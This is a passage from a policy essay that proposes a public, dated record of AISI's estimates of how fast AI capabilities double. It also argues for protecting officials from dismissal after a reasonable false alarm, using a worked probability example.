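WHO often changed its COVID-19 advice by rewriting a web page and marking the change only with a new date. AISI's estimate of the doubling time has already fallen from eight months to under five, and it will probably change again. A public record could list every estimate with its date, its range, the models behind it and the reason for the change. Readers could then see that the estimates had been getting shorter, and ask whether the next one was also likely to be too long.

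The record would also suit advice to the public, like the model CDC announcement that listed in advance the conditions under which it would change. For example, if AISI told hospitals that their current defences were adequate, it could add that it would withdraw the advice once a cheap AI system beat those defences in a test.

Opponents would use the record to argue that AISI keeps changing its mind. The experiments on trust suggest that openly revising an estimate damages trust less than making a confident statement that later proves wrong, but researchers have not tested a record like this over several years. Security is a more practical limit, since AISI sometimes can't explain a change without revealing how a model carried out an attack. In those cases it could publish the new estimate immediately and give the full reasons to a committee of MPs in private.

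### Protection after a reasonable false alarm

De Zoete and Burnikell put their names to the letter, so if AI progress slows and nothing terrible happens, critics can blame them personally, as they blamed David Sencer when he lost his job at the CDC in 1977. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar risk in October 2026, when they told MPs that they had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* lists weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps. But whistleblower rules mainly cover people who expose wrongdoing, so an official whose honest warning turns out to be wrong needs a different kind of protection.

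A fair test would ask whether the warning was reasonable on the evidence at the time. This is much easier if the official wrote down a probability. Suppose she gives ten separate warnings, each with a 20 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that none of them does is

0.8^10 ≈ 11 per cent

Ten false alarms in a row would look terrible in a newspaper but would be only weak evidence that she had judged badly. However, if she had put the chance of each threat at 80 per cent, ten false alarms would be almost impossible unless her judgment was poor.

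Parliament could therefore protect AISI's staff from dismissal over a warning if they had recorded their evidence and estimated probability beforehand. Such a rule could also shield careless officials, and it might encourage staff to give everything a low probability so that no outcome could count against them. Scoring their forecasts would expose both habits, since a forecaster who always says 20 per cent scores poorly when half the events happen. Outside experts should judge disputed cases, because a minister embarrassed by a false alarm is poorly placed to decide whether it was reasonable.
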